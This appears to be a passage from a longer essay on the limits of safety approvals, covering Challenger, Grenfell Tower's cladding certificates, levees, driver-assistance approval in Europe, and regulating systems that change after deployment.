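The space shuttle's booster rockets were built in segments, with two rubber O-rings at each joint to keep hot gas in. The designers did not expect gas to damage the O-rings. On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded one by about a twentieth of an inch.

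Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, investigated the damage. Their tests suggested that an O-ring would still seal with nearly twice as much erosion, and each joint had a backup ring, so they judged the risk acceptable and the shuttle kept flying. When damage appeared again, they compared it with the damage an O-ring had survived in tests, although the original design had allowed for none. In 1985 one ring failed to seal and the gas damaged its backup, but the flights continued.

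In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (1996) uses the term "normalisation of deviance" for the process in which people see a result that departs from what the design predicted, find a reason to accept it, and then treat it as normal. She concluded that managers had mostly followed NASA's procedures, and that each decision looked reasonable compared with the one before. She had expected to find that they knowingly broke rules to keep to the schedule. Pressure to keep flying also contributed, as did the fact that senior managers received information only in summary.

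On the evening before Challenger's launch on January 28, 1986, forecasters predicted freezing weather. Engineers at Thiokol, which made the shuttle's solid rocket motors, recommended against launching with the motor joints colder than 53°F, the lowest joint temperature on any previous flight. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the recommendation. A joint failed during the launch, and all seven astronauts died.

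The presidential commission that investigated the accident compared O-ring damage with the temperature of the joints on earlier flights.

| Joint temperature | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would have been about 1 in 300. But the engineers had compared only the flights with damage, one of which took place at 75°F, so the pattern was hard to see. The shuttle's safe return from 24 flights was also weak evidence, because it was compatible, at 95% confidence, with a loss rate as high as about 12% of flights.

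Vaughan's account explains less about the people who never got used to the damage. In July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned in a memo that a joint failure could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". Managers had this warning and continued the shuttle flights.

Something similar happened with Columbia, which broke up on re-entry in February 2003 after insulating foam damaged its wing during launch. Foam had come off on many earlier flights, contrary to the design requirements, and NASA had come to treat it mainly as a maintenance problem. The investigation board compared the accident with Challenger in Vaughan's terms. Vaughan helped to write that part of the board's report, so it is not fully independent support for her account.

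### Grenfell Tower's cladding

Shortly before 1 a.m. on June 14, 2017, a fridge-freezer caught fire in a fourth-floor flat in Grenfell Tower, a 67-metre block in west London. Within about half an hour, flames had reached the roof. The fire killed 71 people, and a resident who had escaped died seven months later.

A refurbishment completed in 2016 covered the concrete Grenfell Tower with insulation and new panels. Each panel had a 3 mm core of polyethylene, a highly combustible plastic, between two thin sheets of aluminium. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 1 Report* (2019) found that these panels were the main reason the fire spread so fast.

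The manufacturer, Arconic, sold the panels as Reynobond 55 PE. Builders could rivet them flat to a frame, or have them folded into shallow trays called cassettes and hung on hidden rails. In December 2004 a French laboratory tested both forms. The riveted panels received a B on a European scale that runs from A1 to F. The cassettes released heat so quickly that the laboratory stopped the test after about 14 minutes.

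Arconic dismissed the cassette test as a rogue result, did not repeat it at the time, and told customers that both the cassette and riveted forms were class B. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024) found that even the riveted result was probably unrepresentative. In a 2016 email, an Arconic employee described "arranging" the system to pass.

Arconic needed a certificate from the British Board of Agrément (BBA), a commercial certification body, to sell the panels for British housing projects. It persuaded the BBA to certify the panel as a product, regardless of how builders attached it. When the BBA asked for fire test results in 2007, Arconic sent only the result for the riveted form. The laboratory stated in its report that the rating applied only to riveted panels, but the BBA did not ask about cassettes. The certificate the BBA issued in January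 2008 covered both forms without distinguishing between them.

The tests behind the certificate differed from the panels on the tower in several ways.

| | Tests behind the certificate | Panels on Grenfell Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing | Riveted | Cassettes |
| Core, in the British fire tests | Fire-retardant | Ordinary polyethylene |
| Finish | Three specific finishes | Smoke Silver and Pure White |
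| Back face | Solid aluminium panel | Aluminium bonded to polyethylene |

Under the certificate, the panels "may be regarded as having a Class 0 surface", a British rating for surfaces that resist the spread of fire. Arconic had no test showing that the polyethylene version met this standard. A BBA witness said the phrase meant only that official guidance accepted either Class 0 or European class B on tall buildings. The Inquiry called the wording misleading.

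### How the certificates travelled

Arconic sent the certificate in April 2014 to Harley, the cladding subcontractor, which passed it to the main contractor and the architects. Inside Housing's *How the products used in Grenfell Tower's cladding system were tested* reports that the cassettes had failed again in 2011 and that Arconic had already downgraded both forms to class E in January 2014. The company told its sales teams to stop using the "B" rating from February, but its UK saleswoman did not tell the Grenfell team.

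Heath's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week 28* reports that contractors and building control officers told the Inquiry they had trusted products because of their BBA certificates. The insulation behind the panels had a certificate from a different organisation, which represents council building control teams. Inside Housing's *Grenfell insulation firm intentionally dishonestly secured certificate saying product could be used* reports that the officer who approved the tower had seen this certificate. A former employee of Celotex, the insulation's manufacturer, admitted helping to manipulate the fire test by adding fire-resisting boards to the rig.

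Several checks on a building add much less protection if they all depend on the same certificate, because a misleading certificate can make them all fail. The DC-10's three hydraulic systems could likewise all fail from a single cause.

The Grenfell Tower Inquiry concluded that Arconic had deliberately and dishonestly concealed the cassette result from the BBA. Designing Buildings' *Product manufacturers respond to Grenfell inquiry phase 2 final report* reports that Arconic denies misleading any certifier or customer and maintains that the panels were safe to use as a building material. Arconic also argued that designers were responsible for checking that the panels suited each building. The Inquiry partly accepted this, but designers could not consider a test result that Arconic had withheld.

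Dishonesty explains why the certificate was wrong about cassettes, but not why people used it beyond its stated limits. The certificate warned that other colours might perform differently in a fire, and anyone choosing Smoke Silver panels could have read that warning. The Inquiry also thought that a competent professional would have read the whole certificate instead of relying on the Class 0 statement alone.

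### "Stay put"

If a fire breaks out in a British block of flats, residents of other flats are normally advised to stay where they are. This advice depends on compartmentation, the use of fire-resisting walls, floors and doors that are meant to hold a fire in one flat until firefighters put it out. Residents elsewhere are then safer at home than on a smoky staircase. British codes have relied on this principle since at least 1962, and it has usually worked. Blocks built this way usually have no general fire alarm, and Grenfell Tower had only one staircase.

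The new cladding on Grenfell Tower undermined the advice to stay put because it let fire spread from flat to flat around the outside of the building. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry described what happened on the night of the fire.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 00:54 | A resident reports the kitchen fire |
| 01:09 | The fire breaks out into the cladding |
| 01:27 | The fire reaches the roof |
| 01:30 | A caller on floor 22 reports fire entering a flat |
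| 02:35 | The control room decides to tell callers to leave |
| 02:47 | The incident commander withdraws the "stay put" advice |

Birch reports in *Basic assumptions on fighting fires were rendered invalid at Grenfell* that Barbara Lane, a fire engineer who advised the Grenfell Tower Inquiry, found that the conditions for staying put had "substantially failed" by 01:26. The Inquiry concluded that commanders could and should have ordered an evacuation between 01:30 and 01:50, and that this would probably have saved lives. At 01:50, 129 of the 297 occupants were still inside, and only 59 of them got out.

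In 2009, a fire at Lakanal House, a London block of flats, spread between floors and killed six people, showing that compartmentation could fail. National guidance published in 2014 required fire services to prepare for evacuating tall buildings if this happened. But the London Fire Brigade had no evacuation plan for Grenfell Tower and had not trained its commanders to recognise when to evacuate a building. Early in the Grenfell fire, control room staff told callers that the fire was still confined to the fourth floor when it had already reached the top.

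The Inquiry described "stay put" as "an article of faith" within the brigade, according to Inside Housing, and noted a reluctance to believe that a building could breach the building regulations. The firefighters were therefore also relying on other people's approval of the building.

Some politicians thought this criticism of the brigade was misplaced. Diane Abbott called the focus on "stay put" a "diversion" from the cladding and those who had approved it (Inside Housing, *Grenfell Inquiry was absolutely wrong to scapegoat the firefighters, say Labour MPs*). An evacuation would also have been difficult without an alarm, but the staircase was less smoky before 01:50 than later, so waiting made any evacuation more dangerous.

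### Reforms since the fire

The Inquiry's final report made 58 recommendations. The government accepted 49 in full and nine in principle, according to Edwin Coe's *The Government's Annual Report 2026 on its response to the Grenfell Tower*. The UK government's *Progress report September 2026* (2026) also covers three recommendations left over from the first report, and lists 30 of the 61 as complete. The government expects to finish the rest by the end of 2029.

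The Inquiry wanted a single construction regulator to issue product certificates with all supporting test results attached, and manufacturers to give the regulator each product's full testing history, which would have included the failed cassette test. The UK government accepted these recommendations only in principle. It argues that a regulator that certified products would have a conflict of interest, and plans to have the regulator license and oversee private certifiers instead. Manufacturers would still choose and pay their certifiers, so the reliability of certificates would depend heavily on how strictly the regulator supervises them. Both the single regulator and the new product rules still need legislation.

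The Inquiry also called effective compartmentation a "questionable assumption" in buildings with new materials or added cladding, and asked the government to reconsider that assumption in the official fire safety guidance. The regulator consulted on changes to the guidance until July 2026 and expects to make recommendations by March 2027.

Owners have been slow to replace unsafe cladding. By the end of July 2026, they had finished work on 1,833 of the 4,697 residential buildings over 11 metres that the government was monitoring, or 39%. The government thinks it has identified only 64% to 81% of the buildings that will need to join its programmes, so the finished share of all these buildings is probably between 25% and 32%. A bill to speed up the work was before a committee of MPs in November 2026 (Apps, 2026, *Will the government's new remediation bill actually work*).

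Owners of occupied high-rise blocks in England must now also prepare safety cases. These could reveal changes, such as new cladding, that undermine older fire precautions. But the people preparing them could also repeat the Nimrod team's mistake and assume that a building is safe because it has stood for decades without a serious fire.

### Evidence on the other side

These accounts all come from disasters, but many certified systems have excellent records. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024) calculated that an airline passenger's risk of dying fell from 1 in 350,000 per flight boarded in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Better engines, navigation and training also contributed, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from certification.

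The US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat in the 48 years before 1963. After losing the USS Thresher that year, it began a certification programme called SUBSAFE, which covers only a submarine's ability to keep water out and to recover from flooding. The Navy has since lost one submarine, the USS Scorpion in 1968, which SUBSAFE had not certified. Changes in submarine design may explain some of the improvement, but the record shows that an organisation can run a demanding certification programme for decades without reducing it to paperwork. SUBSAFE's narrow scope and frequent audits probably help.

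From the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that did dangerous work with few accidents, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, and called them high-reliability organisations. Staff there watch for small failures and often let the person who knows most about a problem decide, whatever their rank. On a carrier, even a junior sailor can stop flight operations by reporting a danger.

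The researchers chose these organisations partly because they had few accidents, so the studies cannot show how many similar organisations had accidents anyway. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan found a series of near-accidents in the US nuclear weapons forces, whose record had looked very good from outside. Carrier crews also launch and land aircraft many times a day, so they soon learn from small mistakes, whereas a fire brigade may go years without seeing compartmentation fail.

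Hindsight is another reason for caution. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked people to judge how likely different outcomes of a historical event had been. Those who had been told which outcome occurred rated it as more likely than those who had not. Accident investigators also know the outcome. They start from the part that failed, while NASA's managers had to watch hundreds of parts whose failure could destroy a shuttle. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's chairman wrote that he had tried to judge firefighters by what they knew at the time, in a situation none of them had met before.

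This defence is weaker for people who had clear evidence and set it aside. BAE knew it had left hazards open, and Arconic had the cassette test result more than twelve years before the fire.

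## How the public reads a safety approval

Few people who board an airliner or plug in a heater could check its safety themselves. An approval lets them rely on someone with the equipment and training to do it, which is usually sensible.

Suppose manufacturers submit 1,000 models of electric heater for approval for use in dry rooms, and 50 models have a fault that could start a fire there. The test catches 45 of the 50 and wrongly rejects 10 sound models. Of the 945 approved models, 5 are dangerous, so approval cuts a buyer's risk of choosing a dangerous one from 5% to about 0.5%.

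Suppose also that 5% of the models, whether or not they have the first fault, could electrocute someone in a damp bathroom, and that nobody tests for this. About 5% of the approved models will have this second fault, so the approval has not reduced this risk. A buyer would be wrong to conclude that a heater is safe anywhere because it met the requirements for dry rooms.

An approval can also make people feel protected enough to take risks they would otherwise avoid. Actual use may then differ from the use the regulator assumed.

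### Building behind levees

A levee is an embankment that keeps a river off the land beside it. Engineers design it for a flood of a stated size. In the United States, this is often the "100-year flood", which has a 1% chance of being equalled or exceeded in any year. Over a 30-year mortgage, the chance of at least one flood that large is about 26% (1 − 0.99^30).

The geographer Gilbert White described in the 1940s how flood defences encourage people to settle on land that can still flood. This is now called the levee effect. A levee stops the smaller floods that would have reminded residents of the danger, so a large one that gets through may destroy far more.

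American flood insurance rules make land behind levees look safer than it is. Once the federal government accredits a levee against the 100-year flood, lenders no longer have to require flood insurance for the homes behind it. Ludy and Kondolf (2012) surveyed residents of a new development behind such levees in Stockton, California. The residents were well educated and had good incomes, but they generally did not understand that their homes could flood.

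*Reversal of the levee effect towards sustainable floodplain management* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect across the United States, using thousands of levee systems and about 70 years of annual land-use maps. After levee construction, urban expansion accelerated by 62% in the floodplains, compared with 29% in the surrounding counties. Floodplain expansion was therefore about 26% faster than if it had sped up only as much as expansion in the surrounding counties (1.62/1.29).

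*Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains* interprets the extra growth associated with levees as a change in how people perceive flood risk. But land-use maps only show where people built, so they can't establish what those people believed. Towns may also build levees where they already expect to grow, in which case some of the extra growth would have happened anyway. Ding and colleagues found that the effect had weakened since the late 1970s and linked the decline to legislation.

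Researchers also disagree about how much of a levee's benefit this growth cancels. Knox et al. (2022) cite an estimate that US flood losses were 2.5 times higher in the second half of the twentieth century, after the country had spent billions of dollars on flood protection. That comparison is weak evidence of the effect of levees alone, because the country also gained people and property over the same period.

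If a town without a levee floods once every 10 years on average and loses $10 million each time, its average loss is $1 million a year. If a levee reduces the frequency to once every 100 years, the value of the property at risk would have to grow tenfold before average losses returned to that level. Each flood would then cost $100 million. Less growth would be enough if the floods that overtop the levee are also deeper or faster.

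A levee can raise the risk to some buildings even without new development. UC Davis describes a study of the Sny levee system on the Mississippi, which prevents about $51 million in flood damage a year, mostly to farming. The researchers estimated that up to a third of the homes behind the levee face a higher risk of damage than they would without it, because a levee failure is so destructive. In their models, the levee also raised the water at Hannibal, Missouri, by up to 8 feet.

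### How drivers respond to safer cars

Economists and psychologists have looked for a similar response, called behavioural adaptation or risk compensation, among drivers. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that US car safety rules had not reduced road deaths overall, because drivers responded by driving less carefully. Most later studies have found a smaller offsetting effect or none. Cohen and Einav (2003), for instance, found no significant evidence that seat belt laws made people drive more dangerously.

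The best-known evidence for a large offset comes from a Munich taxi company that fitted anti-lock brakes to part of its fleet in the 1980s. Over about three years, the taxis with anti-lock brakes had roughly as many accidents as the others. Observers, who did not know which type of brakes each taxi used, reported that drivers with anti-lock brakes turned more sharply and kept to their lanes less accurately.

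By contrast, the IIHS estimated that electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, roughly halved the risk of a fatal single-vehicle crash. One likely reason is that drivers rarely notice it working, whereas they can feel better brakes every day and adjust to them. If so, drivers should adapt more to a system that visibly steers the car than to either of these.

### Supervised systems that feel self-driving

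Partly automated systems steer, brake and accelerate, but the driver has to watch the road and intervene when necessary. The driver's attention is therefore one of the system's safeguards, and losing it can reduce safety more than the automation improves it.

In 2022 the IIHS published a survey of about 600 regular users of three such systems. None of the three made a car self-driving.

| System | Hands-free driving allowed | Users comfortable treating the car as self-driving |
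|---|---|---|
| General Motors Super Cruise | Yes, on mapped highways | 53% |
| Tesla Autopilot | No | 42% |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist | No | 12% |

Owners reported what they were comfortable doing, which may differ from what they do on the road, and the three groups differed in more than their cars. Still, a system's design seems to matter as well as its name. "Super Cruise" suggests less automation than "Autopilot", but its users were the most likely to treat the car as self-driving, perhaps because they could take their hands off the wheel.

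A system's name affects what people think is safe to do with it when they know little else about it. In an IIHS survey of about 2,000 drivers that identified systems only by product name, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot". No more than 33% thought so for any of the other four names.

In an experiment published in 2020, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US research charity, briefed 90 people on the same partly automated system, calling it "AutonoDrive" for one group and "DriveAssist" for the other. In the first group, 42% thought the name made the system sound more capable than it was, compared with 11% in the second. The "AutonoDrive" briefing also stressed what the system could do, while the other stressed its limits, so the experiment measured the combined effect of the name and the briefing's emphasis.

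The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded in March 2026 that over-reliance on assisted driving had contributed to two fatal crashes in the United States, according to the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC, 2026). It called such systems "primarily" convenience features.

### What the Netherlands approved

On April 10, 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the first approval of the system in Europe. Despite the system's name, the RDW stated in its announcement, "A vehicle with FSD Supervised is not self-driving." The driver remains responsible and must watch the road. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must be able to take hold of it immediately, and they may not read a newspaper. Sensors check the driver's eyes and hands. If the driver keeps failing to pay attention, the system gives warnings and eventually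 becomes temporarily unavailable.

Finland's transport agency, Traficom, likewise treats the driver's monitoring and intervention as the main safeguard. The approval therefore covers a car with an attentive driver. The RDW's claim that the system makes "a positive contribution to road safety" applies when people use it correctly, a condition that others can easily leave out when they repeat the claim.

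Tesla's own messages made it easier to misunderstand what the RDW had approved. The Next Web (2026) reports that the day before the approval, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, posted that a coming version would far exceed human safety "even in completely unsupervised and complex situations". Musk was describing a different version from the one the RDW approved, but a buyer could easily miss that.

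### The evidence behind the approval

According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, the authority spent more than 18 months on its assessment. It carried out over 1,000 test runs, tested for more than 3,000 hours on tracks and public roads, and used data from 1.8 million kilometres of driving in Europe. It also compared test vehicles using the system with recent Teslas without it, and checked how Tesla had collected and analysed the data.

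Tesla had separately given regulators figures suggesting that people driving without the system were up to ten times less safe, and that the system could have prevented 32,000 deaths. *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns* (Gore-Langton, 2026) describes a Reuters investigation in which ten of 11 traffic-safety researchers called these figures misleading marketing. The Dutch infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, told MPs that the figures had played no part in the approval, and refused to reopen it.

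The RDW also weakened its description of the system. In April it called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems", crediting strict monitoring of the driver. In June it wrote "at least as safe as" instead of "safer than".

By mid-June, nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands with the system, "without any relevant incidents". This is weak evidence about deaths, because at roughly five deaths per billion kilometres, close to the Dutch average, ordinary cars would have about an 89% chance of covering that distance without one. The distance also averages only 600 kilometres per car, which gives owners little time to become complacent. *« Pas d'incidents pertinents »* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that by the end of November the RDW still had not needed to act on any relevant incident. That is more reassuring, but its value depends on what the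 RDW counts as relevant and how often drivers had to correct the car.

Outsiders cannot check much of a safety approval like Tesla's. Popa (2026) reports in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* that the RDW sealed its safety review at Tesla's request. The RDW says manufacturers share commercially sensitive information during approval. For now, it requires Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly.

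### The European Transport Safety Council's objections

The ETSC asked governments not to recognise the Dutch approval until someone other than Tesla had publicly answered several questions. It wanted to know how the RDW had assessed over-reliance during months of ordinary use, and who in Europe would investigate crashes, since the EU has no equivalent of the NTSB.

ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026) argues that research has found no convincing safety benefit from assisted driving beyond what crash-avoidance systems already compulsory in the EU, such as automatic emergency braking, provide. It also cites two US investigations of Tesla's software, one into traffic violations such as running red lights and the other into failures to detect or warn of poor camera visibility.

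The RDW says the American and European versions are not comparable. This is a reasonable answer to the evidence about red lights, because different software may handle them differently. It is a weaker answer to concerns about over-reliance, which depends on how people respond to a car that nearly always drives well. The European version's stricter monitoring might reduce over-reliance, but the American crashes cannot show by how much.

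The council also objects to the process. The Netherlands used an exemption for technology that existing rules don't cover, and a committee of member states decides in private whether to extend the exemption to the whole EU. If the committee agrees, the European Commission must start adapting the general rules, so a vote on one company's product also affects what others may sell.

### The new name and the December vote

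Tesla has since changed both the name and the product. It began calling the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites in October but kept "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in the United States, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026). California threatened in 2025 to suspend Tesla's sales over its marketing, but backed down after Tesla began phasing out the Autopilot name and made clear when drivers had to supervise Full Self-Driving.

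The original European version let drivers set the car to exceed the speed limit by up to 50%, which allowed 75 km/h on a street with a 50 km/h limit. The ETSC argued that this broke UN and EU rules. Afonso (2026) reports in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* that in November the RDW approved Tesla's request to lower the maximum to 10%. The setting also returns to zero each time the car starts, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026). Germany had made its support conditional on the new name and the 10% maximum.

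The committee is due to vote on December 15, 2026. Approval requires at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reports that France, an early critic, will vote in favour. A rejection would cancel the approvals that the Netherlands and nearly a dozen other countries have already given.

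### What labels and warnings correct

The evidence on names suggests that "Tesla Assisted Driving" will give new buyers a more accurate first impression, but nobody has yet shown that the name changes how experienced owners drive. Using it for two systems is also a problem, because Tesla tells users of the simpler one, "Tesla Assisted Driving Basic", to keep their hands on the wheel at all times but lets users of the fuller one take them off.

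Jalopnik's *European Tesla Owners Now Have Full Self-Driving* reports that European drivers must also pass an on-screen quiz before they first use the fuller system. The quiz can correct a misunderstanding on the first day, but it can't test what drivers will do after six months of rarely having to intervene.

Warnings during the drive come at the right time and bring attention back. In an IIHS study published in 2024, 14 people drove Teslas for about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 attention warnings. They usually responded within seconds, often just by nudging the wheel. But some learned how to satisfy the system quickly and went back to what they had been doing, so a prompt response did not guarantee that they were watching the road.

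Drivers who are watching the road may still fail to act when automation reaches its limits. In 2018, Victor and colleagues had people drive on a test track for 30 minutes with automation that worked almost perfectly. The vehicle ahead then moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag, which the automation would not avoid. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some drivers had also received explicit instructions about the system's limits. Yet 21 of 76 drivers hit the object while looking at it. The researchers concluded that these drivers had expected their car to avoid it.

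That result is a problem for any approval that relies on cameras to confirm that drivers are attentive, because a camera can detect where drivers are looking but not whether they expect to have to brake. Limits built into the car do not depend on what the driver expects. Tesla's 10% maximum, for example, restricts the speed the system will choose even if the driver misunderstands the system.

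## How regulators approve systems that change after deployment

Regulators usually assess a product at one point in time and expect it to stay much the same while people use it. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) describes US medical device regulation this way, and says that AI-enabled devices, by contrast, tend to change throughout their lives. Makers of automated cars can also send them new software at any time. Even an unchanged product can become less safe if the conditions around it change.

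### Three kinds of change

A hospital that uses software to look for signs of a stroke in brain scans might buy a new scanner, which would give the software images unlike those in its tests. The software's maker might release a new version trained on more scans. The software might also keep learning in use, for example from radiologists' corrections to its results.

| Change | Evidence it weakens | Evidence that still applies |
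|---|---|---|
| The surroundings shift | Tests on data from the old surroundings | Checks that the software does what its designers specified |
| The maker releases a new version | Tests and service experience of the old version | Knowledge of the hazards the software will meet |
| The system learns in use | Tests of the system as it was when approved | Checks on the learning method and on any fixed limits around it |

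The rule of three assumes that the system is used in conditions like those of the test and that it stays unchanged. These assumptions fail when the system is moved to new surroundings or updated, and a system that learns in use keeps changing. If each hospital's copy learns separately, the copies also diverge, so a record pooled from 500 hospitals may not be a good guide to any one of them.

A system that learns in use can also distort the data it learns from. Suppose software warns doctors that a patient is about to develop a dangerous infection, and they prevent it with early treatment. The patient's record then shows the warning signs but no infection. Software that learns from such records may start to classify the signs as harmless and stop giving the warning.

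### An unchanged model and a changed hospital

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Many US hospitals have used a model from the software company Epic that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis from their health records and alerts staff when the risk is high. In 2021 Wong and colleagues compared the model's alerts at 24 hospitals shortly before and after COVID-19 reached them. The hospitals had 35% fewer patients in the later period, but the model produced 43% more alerts. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan's hospital turned the alerts off in April 2020 because so many were false alarms.

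The model had not gone through FDA review, but an approved model would face the same problem. The number of alerts is an imperfect measure of accuracy because some of the new patients were dangerously ill, and severe COVID-19 can cause sepsis. To measure accuracy, researchers have to compare a model's predictions with what happened to the patients.

At the same hospital, Ötleş and colleagues tested a model that predicts which patients will catch *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection. They compared its results on stored records from 2019–20 with its results in live use in 2020–21. The chance that the model rated a patient who caught the infection as higher risk than one who did not fell slightly, from 77.8% to 76.7%. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and outcomes, worsened from 0.163 to 0.189. The model still ranked patients about as well, but its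 probabilities were less accurate, which matters if doctors act whenever the predicted risk passes a fixed level.

The researchers traced most of the decline to how the hospital's computers supplied the data, and little of it to changes in the patients. The live system extracted and processed records differently from the research database used to build the model. A hospital could therefore cause a similar decline by changing its record-keeping software, even if its patients and treatments stayed the same.

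### How much evidence one version can gather

Suppose a fleet of driverless cars covers 400,000 miles a day and receives new software every 56 days, so each version drives 22.4 million miles. If nobody dies in that distance, the upper bound on the death rate is still about 13 per 100 million miles (3/22.4 million), about 12 times the human rate of 1.09. Showing that the rate is below the human one would take 275 million miles without a death. The fleet would need almost two years to drive that far and would go through about 12 versions in that time.

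A dangerous version could easily complete its 56 days without a death. A version with the same death rate as human drivers would have about a 78% chance of doing so, and one with ten times that rate would still have about a 9% chance.

Injuries are more common, so they provide more information about a single version. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, the fleet should have about 15 in 56 days. Suppose the company investigates any version with 23 or more, which would happen only about 3% of the time if the crash rate hadn't changed. The company would then have about a 92% chance of catching an update that doubled the crash rate, but only about a 14% chance if the update raised the rate by 20%. It also wouldn't have the full count until the next version was due.

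Airliner manufacturers avoid much of this difficulty by keeping their designs stable, so the record of older models stays relevant to new ones. Downer calls this design stability. A company that updates its software every few weeks has to show that its versions are similar enough for the record of earlier ones to apply to later ones.

### When evidence can carry forward

The surer the company is that the new version is no worse than the old one, the more the old evidence counts. By Zhao and colleagues' figures, the fleet above would need another 48 days of driving without a death if the company was 99% sure, but another 14 months if it was 80% sure.

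Confidence also declines over a series of updates. If a company is 99% confident that each update does no harm, and its mistakes are independent, it can be only about 89% confident that none of 12 updates did harm (0.99^12). Medical devices approved by comparison with earlier devices have the same problem. A company can reduce it by comparing every new version with both the previous version and the same well-tested version.

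The case for reusing earlier safety evidence is strongest when an update changes only a part that engineers can isolate. If an update affects only the passengers' screen, and the screen cannot send commands to the driving software, the driving record still applies. The effects of retraining a neural network are harder to isolate, because retraining can change all of the network's internal numbers at once. Retraining a car to recognise roadworks might accidentally make it worse at recognising cyclists.

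Engineers can look for such side effects by running the new version on recordings of earlier drives. This works well for checking what the car recognises, but less well for checking how it drives. If the new version brakes earlier than the old one, the recording cannot show how the driver behind would have reacted.

A company can also release an update to a few cars first. If 5% of the fleet above ran the update for two weeks, those cars would drive 280,000 miles. An error that happened once every 10,000 miles would appear about 28 times, so the company would probably find it before updating the other cars. But it would expect only about 0.2 injury crashes in that distance, far too few to show whether the crash rate had changed.

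Another option is to keep some safeguards fixed while the rest of the system changes. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends pairing a high-performance learned controller with a simpler, verified one. A monitor switches to the simpler controller when it detects unsafe behaviour. Engineers can then keep much of their evidence about the monitor and the simpler controller when the learned controller changes.

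However, this evidence may not cover every situation that a new version creates. The new version might bring the car so close to an obstacle that the simpler controller cannot stop in time, or make a mistake that the monitor does not detect. Zheng and colleagues write that combining different kinds of evidence and certifying a system throughout its life remain open research problems.

### The X-15's self-adjusting controls

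Self-adjusting flight controls predate modern machine learning. NASA and the US Air Force flew the X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft, in the 1960s. In the thin air at high altitude, its control surfaces had to move much farther to have the same effect as they did lower down. One of the three X-15s had a system called the MH-96 that adjusted for this automatically. It raised the gain, which is how strongly the control surfaces respond, until they began to oscillate slightly, and then lowered it.

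On November 15, 1967, Michael Adams flew this aircraft to 266,000 feet. An electrical disturbance interfered with its systems during the climb, and it drifted off its heading, probably because Adams misread an instrument. It then entered a spin at about five times the speed of sound. Adams recovered from the spin at around 118,000 feet but was left in a steep dive. The MH-96 should have lowered the gain as the air grew thicker, but violent oscillations in the controls prevented it from doing so. The aircraft pitched up and down with increasing force until it broke apart, and Adams died.

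The same aircraft had survived 64 earlier flights with the MH-96. By the rule of three, that record was consistent with a loss rate as high as about 4.7% per flight. More importantly, none of those flights had tested how the system would behave after a spin at such a speed.

The MH-96 was only part of the cause, since the aircraft would not have been in the dive without the heading error and the spin. In 2010 Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the X-15 with a newer adaptive controller, which kept the aircraft stable in conditions like those of the crash. This suggests that the fault was in the MH-96's method of adjustment, and that self-adjusting controls can be made safer. But the researchers knew which failure they had to prevent, and an aircraft in an unforeseen emergency may not behave as it does in a simulation.

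The MH-96 changed only a few settings, using a rule its designers had written. A neural network that learns in flight could change millions of settings in response to whatever data it received. Its designers would know even less about how it would respond to an emergency late in its service life.

### Freezing the system

A regulator can avoid this uncertainty by prohibiting learning in use, as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has done so far. Its March 2024 guidance covers machine-learning models that are "frozen" at the time of approval and excludes those that learn during operation.

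The guidance also limits how much can depend on a model. Aviation engineers give each piece of software a level based on how serious an error in it could be. Level A is for errors that could be catastrophic, and level B is for hazardous ones. EASA said it would initially accept no machine-learning components at either level. For unsupervised learning, in which a model finds patterns in unlabelled data, it would accept only level D, which is for errors with minor effects.

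In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for AI in aviation (NPA 2025-07), which it presents as a response to the EU AI Act. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the agency explains that under the proposal "continuous or online learning during operations is not permitted in certified environments". Developers may instead retrain a model on the ground and introduce the new version through a controlled, documented process. A second proposal will connect these specifications to the existing aviation rules.

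In June 2026, EASA (2026) released the proposed third issue of its guidance for comment. The draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, and to operations with no human present. Developers can train a system this way in a simulator and freeze it before approval, so covering reinforcement learning does not in itself allow aircraft to learn in flight.

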